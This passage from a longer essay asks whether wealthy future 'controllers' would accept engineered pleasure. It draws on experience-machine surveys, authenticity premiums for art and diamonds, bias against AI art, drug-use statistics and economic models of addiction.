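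Many people would therefore prefer a pleasant imitation of the people they have lost to a life among real strangers. This fits Smith's explanation better than a simple dislike of change, because entering the machine meant the same upheaval for both groups. It also counts against the idea that most people stay out because they value reality itself. But the remaining third would stay out even after losing everyone they loved.

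Smith's broadest objection was that no survey can work, because someone filling in a form is not in the same state of mind as someone facing the machine. The encyclopedia replies that this is an advantage, because people who aren't frightened or tempted judge more calmly, and calm judgements are a better guide to what is good for them. That is a reasonable defence of the surveys as evidence about well-being, but it accepts the difference in state of mind, which matters for premise 4 because a forecast is about what people would do when they face the machine. They might panic at the sight of it, or they might try it for an hour and find that they can't bear to come out, and a survey can't show which.

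### From a bias to a forecast

If people refuse the machine only because they dislike change, their refusal is poor evidence that reality is good for them, though it may still be an excellent predictor of what they will do.

The same bias could also keep a controller in the machine once she was there. Weijers reports that people weigh a gain about half as heavily as an equal loss. Suppose this holds for whole lives, and let v be how good her real life seems to her and m how good life in the machine would seem. Entering means giving up v to gain m, so she would enter only if m is more than 2v. Once inside, she would leave only if v is more than 2m. If m is 1.5v, she would neither enter nor leave. The factor of two comes from studies of much smaller choices and may be wrong here, but any factor above one produces a range in which people stay where they start.

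A single offer of a permanent stay in the machine is therefore about the least promising way to get a controller to accept. Nozick thought the machine's pleasures might be acceptable in limited doses, but none of these surveys offered short sessions. If people could try the machine for an evening, they would not have to take a stranger's word that it worked, and no single decision would feel like the end of their old life.

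Small steps do not remove the bias by themselves, though. Suppose that an hour in the machine is worth 10 to the galaxy owner, and that her real hours range from 2 for sitting through ceremonies to 50 for walking with her daughter. If she counts losses double, she gives up only the hours worth less than 5 to her and keeps most of her old life. She would give up more only if something changed what her remaining hours are worth or how she counts them. She might come to see her time in the machine as normal and stop treating each further hour there as a loss. Her friends might also start to spend their evenings in machines, reducing the worth of dinner with them from 8 to 3. The jump from 42% to 68% in Weijers's survey suggests that this second effect could be large.

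If controllers entered the machine one after another for this reason, each departure would make the next more likely. But controllers are rivals as well as friends. One whose rivals had all entered would have less company but more galaxies within reach, and some controllers would prefer that.

The forecast also depends on whether people refuse mostly from bias or mostly from attachment, because each would be overcome differently. Controllers could correct a bias by asking themselves whether they would leave the machine if they were already in it, and very careful ones might then enter. Löhr's study of philosophers suggests, however, that careful people are less consistent than one would hope. Someone who refuses because of her daughter hasn't made a mistake that an adviser could correct, but the engineer could let the daughter join her. Nozick considered a machine that gave everyone you care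 about a share in the same illusion, and found it less objectionable but still objectionable.

### Would rulers answer like students?

No one has surveyed heads of government or billionaires on this question, so the closest evidence is how answers differ among ordinary people. Among Weijers's 140 online workers, those with more interest in virtual reality were more likely to accept the machine, and so were those who had felt more depressed in the past week. The odds of refusing were roughly 40% lower with each step up the depression scale. People who felt their lives were meaningful and respected tended to refuse. Weijers warns that some of these patterns may be due to chance, because he tested many characteristics without correcting for multiple comparisons.

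The pattern for depression makes sense, since an unhappy person has less to give up. It suggests that controllers would accept less often than the people in these surveys. They would have purpose, respect and every comfort, and status quo bias would make them more attached to a position few others have held. This is consistent with half of De Brigard's students turning down life as a millionaire in Monaco. They had never experienced that wealth, so their answers show only that it did not tempt them away from what they knew. A real millionaire who was used to Monaco would be just as reluctant to leave it.

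Future controllers may also have grown up with such devices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that as virtual reality becomes ordinary, most people may one day stop preferring reality. Someone who has worn a bliss device since childhood would be frightened to take it off, and De Brigard's reversed case would describe her choice better than Nozick's original. Even in that case, roughly half of his students said they would leave the machine. Very long lives could also make controllers more likely to accept, since one who refuses this century may get a better offer in the next, and if she ever accepts, she may never want to leave.

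In the meantime, a minority would accept straight away. The amount of resources this frees depends on how ownership is divided. If everyone owned an equal share and 16% entered the machine, about 16% of all resources could go to other uses, which might be more than people have ever given to anything except themselves. If one person owned everything, that person would have roughly a one in six chance of entering and making all of it available. Otherwise, none of it would be.

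## Why people pay more for the real thing

People who buy an original painting or a mined diamond instead of a convincing substitute give up money for it, unlike people who turn down the experience machine in a survey. Economists treat such purchases as evidence of revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people choose rather than what they say. The authenticity premium is the extra that people give up to get the real thing instead of a copy that serves as well. If it reflects a strong desire for real things, controllers may well refuse a device that offers them the feeling of love or success. But people pay the premium for several reasons, most of which have little to do with whether a perfect copy would satisfy them.

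### Four reasons to pay extra

A collector could buy an exact copy of a drawing for $100, but she pays $10,000 for the original. Her premium of $9,900 might consist of:

- $6,000 for resale value, because she could sell the original later but nobody would buy the copy
- $2,000 for display, because she wants her guests to know that she owns an original
- $1,000 for doubt about the copy's quality, because its ink might fade
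- $900 for the object's history, because she wants the sheet of paper that the artist drew on.

If no dealer, guest or chemist could ever tell the copy from the original, she could sell the copy for the same price, show it to the same guests and expect it to last as long. Only the $900 would still give her a reason to prefer the original, so only that part is direct evidence of whether a perfect substitute would satisfy her. The full $9,900 would overstate how much she cared about the real thing by a factor of eleven.

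Resale value can't explain every premium. Chan, Jin and colleagues point out in *Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects* that this explanation is circular. If people pay more only because others will pay more, it is unclear why anyone wanted the object in the first place.

### Experiments with copies

Young children seldom think about resale, so they are good subjects for isolating how much people value an object's history. Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, tested whether children would accept copies of their own belongings. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, the children saw a scientific-looking machine that could supposedly copy any object. It was really a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice hidden behind a screen slipped in a replica. A quarter of the children refused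 to let the machine copy the object they took to bed every night, and most of the others wanted the original back. They were more willing to accept a replacement for a toy they merely liked.

A four-year-old can't sell his blanket or use it to impress anyone, but he may suspect that the copy will smell wrong, so the experiment doesn't rule out doubts about quality. In a second study, children of six or seven often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy. They didn't prefer the original when the object was valuable for a different reason, so the Queen's ownership evidently mattered to them.

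Newman and Bloom (2012), in *Art and authenticity*, asked adults about original and duplicate artworks. Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, describes one experiment in which 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had painted the scene by coincidence, and they valued the paintings similarly. The rest read that the second artist had copied the first, and they tended to give the first painting an especially high value and the second an especially low one. The researchers told everyone that only one of each painting existed, so rarity can't explain the difference. In another experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor or a furniture maker. They valued a bronze much more highly if the sculptor had worked on it with his own hands than if he had relied on machinery, but this made far less difference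 for furniture.

However, these people were estimating what a work was worth, and may have been guessing what a buyer would pay. If so, their answers mainly show that they knew how the art market works.

*Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects* (Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom, 2011) did more to separate the effect of an object's history from that of its resale value, by comparing market demand with contagion, the belief that an object keeps some remnant of a person who has touched it. In one experiment, a little over two hundred people considered the possessions of famous and unknown owners whose characters were good, bad or mixed. Chan and colleagues calculate from the published statistics that the owner's character explained roughly 22% of the variation in how people valued the objects, while fame explained about 5%. Character also strongly affected whether people wanted physical contact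 with the owner, whereas fame mostly affected how much demand they expected.

In the next experiment, people considered buying and wearing something that had belonged to a celebrity. When the researchers played down an admired celebrity's contact with the item, people were less willing to buy it and expected less pleasure from wearing it than when the researchers emphasised the contact. Playing down market demand also made people less willing to buy the item, but had no detectable effect on the pleasure they expected from wearing it. People therefore seemed to want something besides an investment. When the celebrity was despised, market demand had a clearer effect than contact on willingness to buy, presumably because some people would buy such an item only to resell it.

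These were questionnaires about imaginary purchases, and Chan and colleagues knew of no published direct replication when they planned their own. Chambers (2025), in *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?*, approved their plan to test 1,200 people before they had collected any data. In the meantime, real auctions provide some support, since buyers tended to pay more for things that a well-liked celebrity had touched more. But Smithsonian Magazine reports that this pattern disappeared for objects that sold for over $10,000, most of which were jewels that would have been valuable no matter who had worn them. Contact must still matter for some expensive purchases, because a shirt that Babe Ruth wore in the 1932 World Series sold for $24.1 million in 2024.

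If people pay for such things because they think some essence has rubbed off, well-informed controllers might stop wanting them. *Transforming Celebrity Objects* describes people who seemed to treat the essence as a residue. After an object had been altered, they valued it more highly only if it was made of material the celebrity had touched directly. But someone can want an object for its past without believing in any residue. *The Vanity of Small Differences*, a philosophical paper about art, argues that contagion doesn't clearly lead people to misjudge artworks, even if it began as magical thinking.

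*The Mind in the Object* offers a different explanation, that people value an object as an expression of the person who made it. Its experiments found this effect for symbolic objects, but not for functional or merely decorative ones, and the paper argues that scarcity and touch can't account for it. This distinction helps predict how controllers would react to engineered contentment. Hardly anyone minds whether a log fire or a radiator warmed their feet, and if the galaxy owner thinks of good feelings in this way, she may be quite happy to get them from a device. AI companions are a harder case because she is more likely to insist on the real thing when it expresses what somebody thinks of her, as a love letter does.

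### The same picture under two labels

Researchers can also keep a picture the same and change only what viewers believe about who made it. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the results of many such experiments. Telling people that AI had made a work had small negative effects on how they perceived basic features such as colour (six studies) and on feelings such as liking (27 studies), and a moderate negative effect on their judgements of its meaning and the skill behind it (26 studies).

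*Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the bias was stronger in older people than in younger ones, and stronger online than in laboratories or galleries. De Rooij compares it to early hostility to photography and thinks it may be temporary. The age difference fits that idea, though today's young people might also come to prefer human art as they get older. In one experiment that PsyPost describes, AI had made both paintings, and only people who believed that creativity belongs to human beings showed the bias. Such beliefs could change, but *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a similar bias among readers that was very difficult to overcome.

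Some of the effect may come from doubt about quality, because people may look harder for mistakes when they think a machine painted a picture. The label didn't change the picture itself, so an engineer could preserve viewers' enjoyment by hiding who made it. But a controller who wants her pictures to be made by a person would then be deceived, like the businessman. The experiments also measured how people rated pictures more than what they would give up for them. Viewers who like a picture slightly less when they think AI made it might still choose it over a slightly less beautiful one by a person.

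### Paintings that lose or gain a famous painter

*The Disciples at Emmaus* sold as a Vermeer in 1937 for £1.8 million, according to Jarrett, a figure probably adjusted for inflation. Its value collapsed overnight when it turned out that the forger Han van Meegeren had painted it. A painting's value can also rise just as abruptly. *Salvator Mundi* sold for £45 in 1958, when buyers took it for a copy, and for about $450 million in 2017, when Christie's sold it as a Leonardo, an attribution some scholars still doubt. Restorers had worked on it in between, but no restoration could account for most of the increase.

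These prices show that a picture's value can depend heavily on who painted it, but they don't show how much buyers pay for history alone. A buyer in 2017 could also hope to resell *Salvator Mundi* or impress many people with it. *Time* quotes a lawyer who says that doubts about a work's authenticity affect its value even if the work is genuine, and reports that collectors often quietly sell pieces they have doubts about. This suggests that they worry at least as much about their money as about who painted the work.

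Collectors can also enjoy a fake for years if they don't know it's fake. Taylor (2021), in *Art Forgers and the Deconstruction of Genius*, notes that this happened to people who owned paintings by the German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi, whose work reached Christie's and the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Believing the paintings were real was enough to give these owners pleasure, though few of them would have paid so much if they had known the truth.

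Legal scholar Adler (2023) argues that the art market's norm of authenticity is often arbitrary and is "a mutually agreed upon fiction". If she is right, controllers in a different culture might not care who painted a picture. But people can care very much about things that exist only by agreement, such as money and titles. A controller who wants to own what her rivals prize will want whatever they have agreed to value.

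### Diamonds

Laboratory-grown diamonds are the main counterexample, because many buyers took the substitute once it was cheap and accepted. They have essentially the same chemical and optical properties as mined diamonds, and telling them apart generally takes special tests. In a survey of American couples by the wedding-planning company The Knot (2026), 61% of engagement rings had a laboratory-grown centre stone. Jeffay (2026) gives the earlier shares as 12% in 2019, 46% in 2023 and 52% in 2024. An insurer's figure is a little lower, at just over half of newly appraised rings (Lemick, 2026, *Lab-grown diamonds reach 51% of new engagement rings in 2026*), perhaps because people are more likely to insure an expensive mined stone.

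The price below for a one-carat lab-grown diamond comes from News Anyway's *Natural Diamond Market Split Deepens as Lab-Grown Stones Reshape Demand* (2026), and the price for a mined one comes from IBTimes UK's *Natural Diamonds Hit Century Lows*. The other figures come from The Knot.

| | Laboratory-grown | Mined |
|---|---|---|
| One-carat stone, 2025 | $845 | about $4,200 |
| Average spending on a ring, 2024 | $4,900 | $7,600 |
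| Average spending on a ring, 2025 | $4,300 | $7,000 |
| Average size of stone, 2025 | 2.0 carats | 1.6 carats |

The two one-carat averages may cover somewhat different stones. News Anyway cites the analyst Paul Zimnisky as saying that lab-grown diamonds can generally sell for about a tenth of the price of comparable mined ones. Steep price cuts explain part of the gap. Distractify's *A Diamond Can Look Expensive Without Being Expensive* reports that wholesale prices of lab-grown stones fell 26% in 2025 and were 13% lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. By July 2026 they were falling more slowly, according to JCK's *Lab-Grown Diamond Prices Show Signs of Stabilizing* (2026).

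Buyers have little reason to doubt the quality of a laboratory-grown diamond, and guests can't see the difference. Apart from resale value, a mined stone mainly offers its history, and most couples evidently didn't think that was worth several thousand dollars. The history can even count against it, since 40% of couples said it was important that their stone was laboratory-grown.

Couples may care so little about a mined diamond's geological past because nobody they love was part of it. The history they care about begins when one of them proposes. A woman who had worn a ring with a laboratory-grown diamond for thirty years would probably refuse to exchange it for an exact duplicate, much as the children refused to give up their blankets. People seem to accept a substitute more easily before they are attached to a particular thing, so a controller might accept an artificial new friend much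 more readily than a copy of her daughter.

Lab-grown diamonds also saved couples less money than their price would suggest. Couples who chose them bought larger stones and still spent over 60% as much on the ring as couples who chose mined diamonds. Gioiellis' *Scende ancora il prezzo dei diamanti di laboratorio* reports the same pattern in early 2026, when prices fell but average spending stayed the same because shoppers bought larger or better stones. If bliss takes few resources, the galaxy owner could likewise seek more or better bliss, unless at some point she has enough.

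### When the copy is secret, cheap or familiar

Nobody seems to have measured what a buyer would pay for an original that she could never sell, show or mention to anyone. A proper experiment would seal the original and a perfect copy in a collector's house, then raise the price of the original until she chose the copy. That price would measure how much she valued the original's history. The findings about children's blankets and the pleasure people expect from wearing an admired person's clothes suggest that the price would often be above zero, but they don't show how far above.

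Low prices clearly helped laboratory-grown diamonds sell, though the stones also became more familiar and easier to find. Price would matter much less to someone who controlled a galaxy, because they could always afford the real thing without noticing the expense. Suppose a mined diamond costs $3,400 more than a laboratory-grown one, and two couples would each pay up to 1% of their wealth extra for the mined stone. The couple with $50,000 would pay only $500 extra, so they choose the laboratory-grown stone. The couple with $50 million would pay up to $500,000 extra, so they buy the mined one, although they care about it exactly as much as the first couple does.

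Diamond sales suggest that some buyers still pay more for the real thing. News Anyway reports that sales of natural stones between 2.5 and 2.74 carats grew by 19% in 2025, while sales of those under two carats generally fell. American women who bought a natural diamond spent an average of $4,063, 25% more than in 2023. So although most couples accepted a substitute, that is weak evidence that very rich people would.

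Controllers might accept a substitute once it becomes familiar, even if its low price doesn't persuade them. The rapid rise in laboratory-grown diamonds and the weaker bias against AI art among young people suggest that substitutes become more acceptable as people get used to them. But the diamond buyers were also saving thousands of dollars, and familiarity alone may change minds more slowly.

### A high price and a high use of resources

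Even controllers who always insist on the real thing may use very few resources, because paying a high price doesn't necessarily use many resources. Suppose the galaxy owner and another galaxy owner both want the same Vermeer, and the seller has no other use for the painting. The first galaxy owner wins the auction with a bid of ten billion stars. The seller now owns the stars, but they burn no faster. The painting still needs only a dry room at a steady temperature, which might take about as much power as the bliss device.

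The price depends mainly on how much her rival can offer. If both owned twice as many stars, the winning bid might double, although the painting would need no more power than before. The seller then decides what happens to the ten billion stars. If he has everything he wants for himself, he can use them for other ends, just as she could have if she had kept them and been satisfied. A premium on a unique object moves wealth from one owner to another, so satisfying selfish wants need not take much more energy or matter when people refuse substitutes.

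This reasoning applies only when paying more can't produce more of the real thing. Nobody can make another Vermeer, but high prices for mined diamonds lead to more mining. If controllers valued stones from untouched planets, they might take many planets apart to get them. Even then, the difference in price between a real thing and its substitute would be a poor guide to the difference in the resources each requires. Laboratory-grown diamonds are much cheaper than mined ones, but Fortune (2025) notes that they still take a lot of energy to produce.

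Rivals may also fight over a unique object instead of bidding for it. Suppose that two controllers each value the Vermeer at V, that each one's chance of getting it equals her share of what they both spend on fighting, and that neither gets back what she spends. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first expects to gain

V·x/(x + y) − x

When both spend V/4, neither can do better by spending a different amount. Together they spend half the painting's value. In the auction, the seller would have received the stars, but here they have gone into weapons, and nobody can use them for anything else.

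A controller might waste resources even without a fight. If she expects more auctions, she may hold on to galaxies she has no other use for, so that nobody can outbid her, and their stars will burn out while she waits. She and her rivals could avoid both fighting and hoarding by drawing lots for the Vermeer, provided the losers could be trusted to let the winner keep it.

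## What drug use reveals about the demand for pleasure

People who take cocaine at a party mostly want the way it makes them feel, so the drug trade is the nearest thing to an existing market in pleasure produced by technology. It provides some evidence about premise 4, that controllers would accept lasting pleasure or contentment if offered it. Drug users spend money and sometimes damage their health, so their choices are stronger evidence than survey answers. But no drug on the market is like the galaxy owner's device, which is safe and never wears off.

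### How many people use drugs, and how often

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that 331 million people used drugs in 2024 (UN News, 2026). That is 6.2% of the world's population aged 15 to 64, up from 5.2% a decade earlier. The estimate covers non-medical use of internationally controlled drugs, so it leaves out alcohol, tobacco and coffee. It includes people who took a drug only once that year. Anderson (2026) notes in *Half a Million Dead, One in Twelve Treated* that better data explain part of the rise, and that much of the world still reports very little.

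Cannabis had 256 million users, compared with 63 million for opioids, 32 million for amphetamines, 25 million for cocaine and 21 million for ecstasy. So a fairly mild drug is far more popular than the ones with a reputation for intense pleasure, though it is also cheaper and easier to get in most places.

Alcohol is far more popular than any of these. The World Health Organization's 2024 report on alcohol estimated that 44% of people aged 15 or over had drunk some in 2019. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 54% of American adults said they drank, the lowest share since Gallup first asked in 1939, and the drinkers reported an average of 2.8 drinks in the past week. The body clears roughly one drink an hour, so an average drinker spent about three of the week's 112 waking hours under the influence of alcohol. People typically report about half of the alcohol that shops and bars sell, but doubling the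 figure still gives only about 5% of waking hours.

The average American household spent $637 on alcohol in 2023, less than 1% of its budget, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But a small minority does much of the drinking. The economist Philip Cook estimated in *Paying the Tab* (2007) that the top tenth of American adults drank more than half of all the alcohol, while about 30% drank none. RAND researchers estimated that Americans spent nearly $150 billion on cannabis, cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine in 2016. Much of that money came from people who used the drugs daily or almost daily. Spending is therefore a poor guide to what a typical person wants.

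Cannabis users are less likely than drinkers to treat their drug as an occasional pleasure. Caulkins (2024) found that 17.7 million Americans reported using cannabis daily or nearly daily in 2022, compared with 14.7 million who drank that often. Among people who had used each drug in the past month, the median drinker drank on four or five days, while the median cannabis user used it on 15 or 16. Some daily cannabis users were treating pain or poor sleep. Even so, a substantial minority of people will alter their mood on most days if the drug is cheap and they can still function the next morning.

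### Who becomes dependent

Most people who try a drug never become dependent on it. *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants* (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994) used interviews with 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54. It counted people as dependent if they had ever had at least three of nine signs, such as withdrawal symptoms or failed attempts to cut down, that lasted at least a month or kept coming back over a longer period.

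*Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues, 2010) uses a later American survey to estimate how likely users were to become dependent within ten years of first use and over their lifetimes. Its results, as quoted by the reference site Drug Policy Facts, appear below beside the earlier ones.

| Drug | Users ever dependent when interviewed (Anthony and colleagues) | Dependent within ten years (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues) | Dependent at some time in life (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues) |
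|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 32% | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Heroin | 23% | not estimated | not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 5.9% | 8.9% |

The two lifetime figures for tobacco differ partly because the studies defined users differently. Anthony and colleagues included anyone who had smoked even one cigarette, whereas the later survey generally included only people who had smoked at least 100. The later study also projected what would happen to users as they grew older.

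People who use a drug regularly are at much greater risk of dependence than people who have only tried it. Cougle (2021) reports that about half of Americans who had used cocaine weekly in the past year were dependent. Only about a fifth of people who try cocaine ever become dependent, so most of them probably never use it weekly. Worldwide, Anderson's figure of 63 million people with drug use disorders amounts to 19% of those who used drugs in 2024.

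Dependence is also a poor measure of pleasure. Few people would call smoking one of life's great pleasures, yet tobacco has the highest figures in the table. The nine signs concern loss of control, withdrawal and harm, and someone could have all of them without enjoying the drug. Nicotine would be a better model than ecstasy if the engineer wanted customers who could not stop, but a bad model for contentment.

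### Would richer people use more?

Controllers will be able to afford any drug, so it helps to know how drug use varies with income. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2020* reports that in rich countries, wealthier people are more likely to use drugs but poorer people are more likely to develop disorders, with middle-income groups in between. Studies of American and Swedish teenagers similarly found more experimenting in affluent schools and more disorders in vocational ones. In Brazil, 16.6% of people with a university degree had ever used a controlled drug, compared with 8.2% of those who had not finished elementary school, but recent use did not differ significantly. Drinking also rises with income in the United States. In a 2022 Gallup survey, 80% of adults in households earning at least $100,000 said they drank, compared with 49% of those in households earning less than $40,000.

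*Transitions in Illicit Drug Use Status Over 3 Years*, a study of how people start and stop using drugs, cites American data in which users with higher incomes and more education were less likely to become dependent on cannabis or cocaine. If money itself protects people from dependence, controllers would be more likely than others to try a pleasure device but less likely to become dependent on it.

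But dependence also makes people poor. UNODC cites a review of 130 studies which concluded that drug disorders raise the risk of losing a job, and that unemployment raises the risk of relapse after treatment. In a study of 172 people who moved from a poor neighbourhood to a richer one, the share using drugs weekly fell from 36% to 17%, which is some evidence that circumstances matter. The moves weren't randomly assigned, though, so some of these people might have cut down anyway.

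Wealth also brings leisure, which could have the opposite effect. Drug users in Catalonia, England and Poland who used more during a recession mainly attributed the increase to having more free time. A systematic review did not support their explanation, but it would be worrying if free time had this effect on the galaxy owner, who never needs to work again.

Even the rich people in these surveys mostly have jobs to keep and laws to obey. The Mughal emperor Jahangir, who ruled much of India from 1605 to 1627, had few such constraints. By his own account, he at one time drank twenty cups of double-distilled spirits a day, and later cut down and took opium as well. His brothers Murad and Daniyal both drank themselves to death. Jahangir spent decades intoxicated and left much of the government to his wife Nur Jahan, but he still kept his armies, commissioned paintings and laid out gardens. One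 case proves little, but it shows that a ruler can get all the pleasure he likes from drugs and still want other things.

### When something else is on offer

How strongly a drug attracts people depends partly on what else they could be doing. The sociologist Lee Robins showed this in a study of American soldiers who came home from Vietnam in September 1971. Heroin in Vietnam was cheap, and so pure that most users could smoke it. Nearly half of the enlisted men had tried heroin or opium there, and about a fifth said they had been addicted. Only 5% of the addicted men became addicted again in their first year at home, and only 12% did so, even briefly, within three years. About half of them took heroin at least once after their return, so most of those who used it again did not go back to regular use.

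The soldiers had left behind boredom, danger, the places where they used to take heroin, and a cheap supply of it. American heroin was weaker and more expensive, and users usually injected it, which many of the men disliked. Robins's study therefore shows that even addicted people can give up an intense pleasure when their lives change, but not how many would have done so if heroin had been as cheap and pure in the United States as in Vietnam.

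Experimenters can let rats choose between a drug and another reward that takes the same effort to get. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues had rats choose between one lever that delivered a dose of cocaine into a vein and another that delivered water sweetened with saccharin. Ninety-four percent of the rats preferred the sweet water, and higher doses of cocaine did not change that. In a later analysis of many such experiments, Ahmed's group found that even among the rats with the heaviest past use, no more than about 15% preferred cocaine.

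These results suggest that Olds's rats may have pressed the lever thousands of times because they were in an otherwise empty box with nothing better to do. But the choice also depends on timing. When Ahmed's group let rats choose again while the last dose was still working, most of them shifted to cocaine, perhaps because cocaine suppresses appetite. A controller who decided each morning, sober, whether to use her device might choose differently from one who decided while wearing it.

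The sweet water is also weak evidence that animals prefer anything to pleasure. Saccharin has no calories and offers little except its taste, so the rats may have chosen the better of two pleasures. Marco Venniro and colleagues (2018) instead let rats choose between a drug and a minute with another rat. The rats, including those that had shown signs of addiction, nearly always chose company over methamphetamine or heroin. They went back to the drug if the experimenters delayed the meeting or punished them for choosing it. They lived alone between sessions, which probably made them value company more.

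Rat Park is better known than Venniro's work but supports the same general idea less reliably. In the late 1970s, the Canadian psychologist Bruce Alexander and his colleagues kept some rats alone in cages and others together in a large enclosure with toys and nesting places. The caged rats generally drank much more of a sweetened morphine solution. But the groups were small, the researchers had trouble measuring how much each rat drank, and Bruce Petrie tried to repeat the finding in 1996 and could not. He suspected that the supplier had changed its strain of rats. Other experiments have found that surroundings affect some kinds of drug taking but not others. Rat Park therefore doesn't establish that loneliness causes addiction and company cures it, as popular accounts often conclude.

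If people resemble these rats, a controller with good friends and absorbing projects would find a drug-like device easy to turn down. But her device would be harder to resist than cocaine. She also might not have to choose between it and her friends, since people often drink because they are with friends.

### Three economic readings of a habit

Economists have three well-known models of addiction, which differ on whether an addict who buys a drug is getting what she wants.

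Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, suppose that past use builds up a stock S, part of which fades in each period. If c is current use and d is the share that fades, then

next S = (1 − d)S + c

In Becker and Murphy's model, more past drug use makes the user worse off, through tolerance or damage to her health, but it also makes another dose more valuable to her. She foresees both effects, compares all the paths her life could take, and chooses the best. An addict who chooses this way may still be miserable. Becker and Murphy suggest that people often turn to drugs because they are unhappy, for instance after a divorce, and would be even unhappier if someone stopped them.

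The rational addiction model predicts that smokers will cut down now if they expect cigarettes to cost more later, since smoking today makes tomorrow's cigarettes harder to do without. Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman later found this pattern in American cigarette sales. But Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst (2004) ran the same kind of test on milk and found that milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes, so the test evidently produces false positives too easily.

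Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi (2001) found better evidence that smokers look ahead. Smoking fell after American states passed a tax rise but before it took effect. They also showed that people who look ahead can still be inconsistent. In their model, a person multiplies the value of everything that will happen later by an extra factor β, which is less than one, so she gives today's satisfaction more weight than she would think it deserved on any other day. She may sincerely plan to stop next month, then make the same plan again when next month comes.

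Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2004) depart further from Becker and Murphy. In their model, a person starts each day in a cold mode and chooses sensibly between, say, a party, an evening at home and a clinic. Her choice affects which cues she meets. A cue such as the smell of smoke may then switch her into a hot mode, in which she takes the drug regardless of her preferences. Each use makes the switch more likely in future. Bernheim and Rangel based the hot mode partly on the brain research that separates wanting from liking. In this model, use in the hot mode is a mistake, so it doesn't show whether the user values the drug.

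Suppose that a woman buys one dose every Friday for $20, and that it leaves her feeling ill on Saturday. She would think $30 a fair price for avoiding the illness if she gave Saturday full weight. Let p be what Friday's pleasure is worth to her. If she decides as Becker and Murphy describe, she buys only when

p ≥ 20 + 30 = 50

so her purchases show that the pleasure is worth at least $50. If instead she has Gruber and Köszegi's preferences with β equal to one half, Saturday's illness counts for only $15 on Friday night, and she buys when

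p ≥ 20 + 15 = 35

Her receipts are the same in both cases. If p is really $40, she loses $10 a week by her own standards, or $520 a year. In that case, on Monday she would prefer not to buy on Friday. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, p could even be zero, if she passes the dealer every Friday and the sight of him makes her buy.

The models differ on whether she would pay on Monday to stop herself from buying on Friday. A rational addict never would. A buyer with β equal to one half would pay up to $5 when p is $40, because the $10 she would save later in the week counts for half as much on Monday. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a similar choice, a savings account whose contents they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11% signed up, but people who received the offer were three percentage points more likely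 to pass the test than people who did not. Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found that people likely to smoke reported being happier after cigarette taxes rose, which is hard to explain if smokers were already doing what suited them best.

These results favour the models in which some purchases go against the buyer's own wishes, at least for cigarettes. Take-up in the Philippines was low, perhaps because some smokers are happy to smoke, but others may have wrongly expected to stop without help or disliked locking up their money.

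The disagreement would partly disappear if the device were harmless. If the woman felt perfectly well on Saturday, she would buy the dose under both Becker and Murphy's model and Gruber and Köszegi's whenever the pleasure was worth $20, because there would be no later costs for her to underweight. But the galaxy owner may regard neglected children or an unfinished palace as a later cost of her bliss, and then the two models would disagree again. Bernheim and Rangel's worry applies even to a device with no costs, because the owner might put it on by reflex without valuing it.

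### What abstainers and addicts leave open

The billions of people who never touch drugs may still want artificial pleasure. If a man decides as Becker and Murphy describe, declining the Friday dose shows only that he values it at less than $50. He might value it at $45 and gladly accept the same feeling if it were free and caused no illness afterwards, or he might dislike the whole idea. Real abstainers may also fear arrest, addiction, liver damage or family disapproval, and many know that the drug would please them less as they got used to it. About half of the people in the earlier survey accepted the pleasure pill, so many abstainers might accept a drug without these drawbacks.

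Cannabis gives a rough idea of what happens when some of a drug's drawbacks shrink. In Caulkins's data, fewer than a million Americans reported daily or near-daily use in 1992, compared with 17.7 million in 2022. By then, many states had legalised the drug, it had become stronger, and fewer people disapproved of it. Some of the increase may be due to people admitting more readily to something legal, but it is too large for that to explain all of it.

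Heavy users, however, may get very little of what they want. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 68% of American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit, about half had tried in the past year, and fewer than one in ten had succeeded. Like Portenoy's patient, these smokers keep using something they wish they did not want.

Only one in 12 people with drug use disorders received any treatment in 2024, according to UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026), but that does not show that the rest are satisfied. Anderson lists high costs, long waiting lists, stigma and the threat of prosecution among the reasons people go untreated. The report he describes also found that women more often begin using drugs to relieve pain, depression or anxiety. Such a user is trying to escape feeling bad, so we can learn little from her habit, or from the depression trials, about a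 controller who already feels well.

### Pleasure on some evenings

Drug use is much better evidence for the more modest claim that many people sometimes want to adjust their mood a little. Billions of people drink alcohol or coffee, in cultures with very different ideas about how to live. Most drinkers will have a glass of wine after a dull day, even if they value feelings that fit their circumstances.

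There is much less evidence that most people want to feel as good as possible all the time. In the American government's 2024 drug survey, about 134 million people had drunk alcohol in the past month. Fewer than half of them had drunk at least five drinks (four for women) on a single occasion, and only about one in nine had done so on five or more days. Another drink from an open bottle at home costs nothing extra, so price does not explain why most people stop. They stop partly to avoid hangovers, but also because they want to follow the conversation and remember the evening.

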